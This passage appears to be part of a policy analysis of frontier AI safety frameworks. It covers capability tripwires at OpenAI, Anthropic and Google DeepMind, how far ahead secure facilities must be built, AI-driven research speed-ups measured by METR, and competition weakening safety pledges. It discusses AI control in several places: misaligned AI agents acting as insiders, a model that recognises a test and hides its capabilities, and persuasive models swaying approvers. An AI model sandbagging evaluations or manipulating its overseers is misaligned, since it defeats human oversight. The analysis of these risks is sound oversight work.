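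Dates work better for the safeguards themselves, because they make delays visible. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had until January 2027 to build an automated system for finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters. The system had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty programme, and Anthropic reported meeting the goal in October 2026.

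**Growth in effective compute** tracks progress more closely than a count of chips, which misses improvements from other sources. But it is harder to measure as a trigger, because someone has to estimate how much algorithms have improved. Anthropic's early policy also required a safety margin so that tests would remain valid while effective compute grew sixfold. The company later said its methods could not confidently predict such a margin, and that in one field it had relied on rough predictions instead.

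**Tripwires** respond to what a model can do, so developers attach their strongest requirements to them:

| Developer | Examples of tripwires | Effect of crossing one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | High requires safeguards before release; Critical also requires them during development |
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Further analysis of the risks and consideration of stronger safeguards |
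| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | "Critical capability levels", including harmful manipulation and automated AI research | Stronger security and a safety case before release, and before large-scale internal use for AI research |

The best arrangement combines the three kinds, as Hastings-Woodhouse's reporting rules do. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, combined two of them. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular uses.

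### From High to Critical in seven months

A tripwire can quickly go from hypothetical to urgent, as it did for OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI defines High capability as something that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as something that could open unprecedented new ones. On 5 February, it treated the newly released GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking as a precaution. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might be Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed this.

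According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

As an immediate result of the August decision, OpenAI began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, in addition to training and tests. It also required its strictest security for work involving the model, and much of that work had to wait for new, better isolated computing environments.

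OpenAI had not prepared all of this beforehand and was still drafting new rules after the model that required them had arrived. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the company's 2025 framework, had warned that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework in August, and that most of it dated from 2023.

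Reaching the Critical tripwire does not rule out a release. On 5 November, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped to write working attacks on 948 weaknesses, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI sent the most serious findings to the people who maintain Linux, with proposed fixes, so the release may help defenders.

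OpenAI has since described a fuller system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it knows less about the model's alignment. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding software. This shift is practical, since a model that works for customers cannot stay in a sealed network. But it makes OpenAI depend more on alignment, the safeguard that is hardest to verify, as the model gains more opportunities to cause harm.

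### Building before the need

A project can change its monitoring rules in a day, but a secure building may take years to put up, so it must suit the AI systems that will exist when it opens. Suppose a secure site takes 24 months to build, and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months. That length will double six times during construction, a 64-fold increase. If AI can do ten-hour tasks when construction starts, it will be able to do 640-hour tasks, or about four months of full-time work for a person, when the site opens.

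The project can also work backwards from the danger. Suppose it needs the site by the time AI can do tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The right moment to start building depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Task length at which building must start |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 256 times | 4 hours |
| 4 months | 64 times | 16 hours |
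| 7 months | 11 times | 93 hours |

The trend is uncertain enough for any of these rows to be plausible. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but closer to every four months in 2024. It counted a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeded half the time, but a security designer might care more about what a model can do reliably, or once in 100 attempts. Most of the tasks involved software and had clear answers. Testing the trend further ahead would require many tasks that take months, and few people have timed themselves on those.

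The pace of progress could also change during construction. If the doubling time fell from four months to two after the first year, there would be nine doublings instead of six, or 512-fold growth. If progress stalled, the project would have paid for a highly secure facility before it needed one.

A project can limit both risks by starting with whatever takes longest or is hardest to change later, such as the location, the walls and the separation between networks, and choosing software and monitoring equipment much closer to opening. The SL5 Task Force's goal of activating top-level security within six months follows the same reasoning. If the slow construction were already complete and task lengths doubled every four months, they would grow only 2.8-fold between the decision and the activation.

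### When AI does much of the research

Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude contributed, so the figure is only a rough guide.

METR instead measured the results. Its central estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved on the company's index of tests 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively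 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model reported much larger gains, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. METR also warned that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate real improvement. For now, most of the speed-up comes from AI that assists researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. That shift would change several of the practices a project relies on.

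As AI agents produce more of a project's work, the share that people read can shrink. Suppose agents propose 10,000 code changes a day, and 200 engineers each read 25 of them. If no two engineers read the same change, people see half of the changes. If the agents then produce four times as much, the same engineers see only one in eight, and requiring two readers per change would reduce this to one in 16. Engineers cannot report a danger in work that nobody has read. A project could bar unreviewed changes to some areas, such as the monitoring software and the training instructions, even if this slows the research.

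If Anthropic now makes about two years' progress in one, an annual audit covers twice as much change as it used to. Reviewers do not read faster as models improve, so making the next stage wait for the review is safer than shortening their deadlines. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. The company also warned that people might lose practical control as AI took over more of the research.

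**AI systems as insiders.** An AI agent that writes training code has the access of a trusted employee, but a project cannot run an ordinary background check on it. Copies of a model would also share any misalignment, whereas employees can be disloyal independently. If a project has 1,000 employees who each have an independent 0.1% chance of being disloyal, there is a 63% chance that at least one is, but two disloyal employees are unlikely to end up checking each other's work. If the project instead uses 1,000 copies of a model that has a 0.1% chance of being misaligned, probably none of the copies will be misaligned. But if the model is misaligned, all 1,000 copies are, including those that do the checking. Each agent should have its own limited permissions and its own log, and no group of copies should be able to approve a dangerous step without a person.

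Harris and Harris's rule that no one should consult a highly persuasive model alone would help if the model had to convince two people with different concerns, but less if both read the same persuasive memo. For the most important decisions, such as whether to train a successor, one approver could see the test results but not hear the model's arguments directly. People who had heard them would then have to explain them to someone the model had not influenced.

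### Can anyone tell when a threshold has been crossed?

A critic could object that all these rules depend on measurements nobody can make reliably. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below two, but its confidence interval extends well above and below two, and it uses a later comparison period. A model that recognises a test can also hide its capabilities.

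People who know the evidence well have disagreed or changed their minds about whether the threshold has been reached. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had probably been crossed. In a stock-market filing on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching the threshold. Eight days later, it said the threshold should be treated as reached, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo.

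The thresholds also change. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold to clarify that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, and in May it revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The company publishes marked-up versions that show some of these changes. When a developer rewrites a threshold it is close to reaching, outsiders may still struggle to tell a correction from an excuse.

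The best answer to this objection is to put safeguards in place before anyone can prove they are necessary. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier AI research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI similarly tightened its rules for Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating.

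A project could make this automatic by applying the stricter rules whenever the upper end of the uncertainty range crosses the threshold. With METR's figures and a threshold of two, the stricter rules would already apply, whereas they would not if the project used the central estimate. This gives developers a reason to fund better measurements, since a narrower range could spare them an unnecessary safeguard.

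Some safeguards introduced early will turn out to be useless, and staff may stop taking the rules seriously if every model triggers them. But introducing safeguards late can be worse. If a secure building opens six months late, the project has nowhere safe to keep its model in the meantime, while starting monitoring six months early wastes some computing power.

### How competition lowers the bar

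The capabilities that make a model more dangerous usually make it more valuable too, so developers face the most pressure to relax a rule when it matters most. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). Its conditions included announcing the change and keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one could loosen the rules for all of them, a version of Yudkowsky's merger problem that can arise even if the developers stay separate.

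The clearest example is a pledge that Anthropic has since dropped. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how earlier versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The company now publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

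Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexibility to being bound in advance. A serious argument for this position is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones will build the most capable models, and the careful company will have less influence over what happens next. In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

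Critics replied that Anthropic had always been free to pause, and that the pledge was meant to bind the company when pausing became painful. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic cannot. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin later listed the change among decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos. Both lists can be accurate, because outsiders cannot count on a company to choose safety next time even if it has often done so voluntarily.

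The claim that one company cannot slow down alone now looks too strong. OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice in 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, though no law required it to. But the training pauses lasted days or weeks and followed embarrassing incidents, so they provide little evidence that a company would wait a year while its rivals continued.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he now says that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. He wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and that set speed limits to prevent full self-improvement and control the pace of the most advanced development. Such laws would weaken the argument about competitors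 inside the United States, but not the argument about China. Enforcing a speed limit would also require much more precise measurement, since METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to determine whether a company had exceeded a limit of two.

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The promise resembles the old pledge but has no threshold for judging whether Anthropic was keeping it. The company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of that day, and any product delay could now cost its shareholders a great deal.

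A trust meant to protect Anthropic's mission can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who warns that founders and employees could override the trust this way in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Anthropic employees' wealth now depends partly on the share price, as OpenAI employees' wealth did in 2023.

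The leaders of a state-scale project would not have to answer to shareholders, but they would face the same temptation to loosen safety rules whenever they received intelligence that a rival was catching up. The project could therefore make its rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Either the head of security or the board could raise a requirement immediately without anyone else's approval, while lowering one would require new evidence about the model and the consent of a body outside the project. A rival's progress would not count as such evidence because it does not show that the model has become less dangerous, although it may be a reason to accept more danger.
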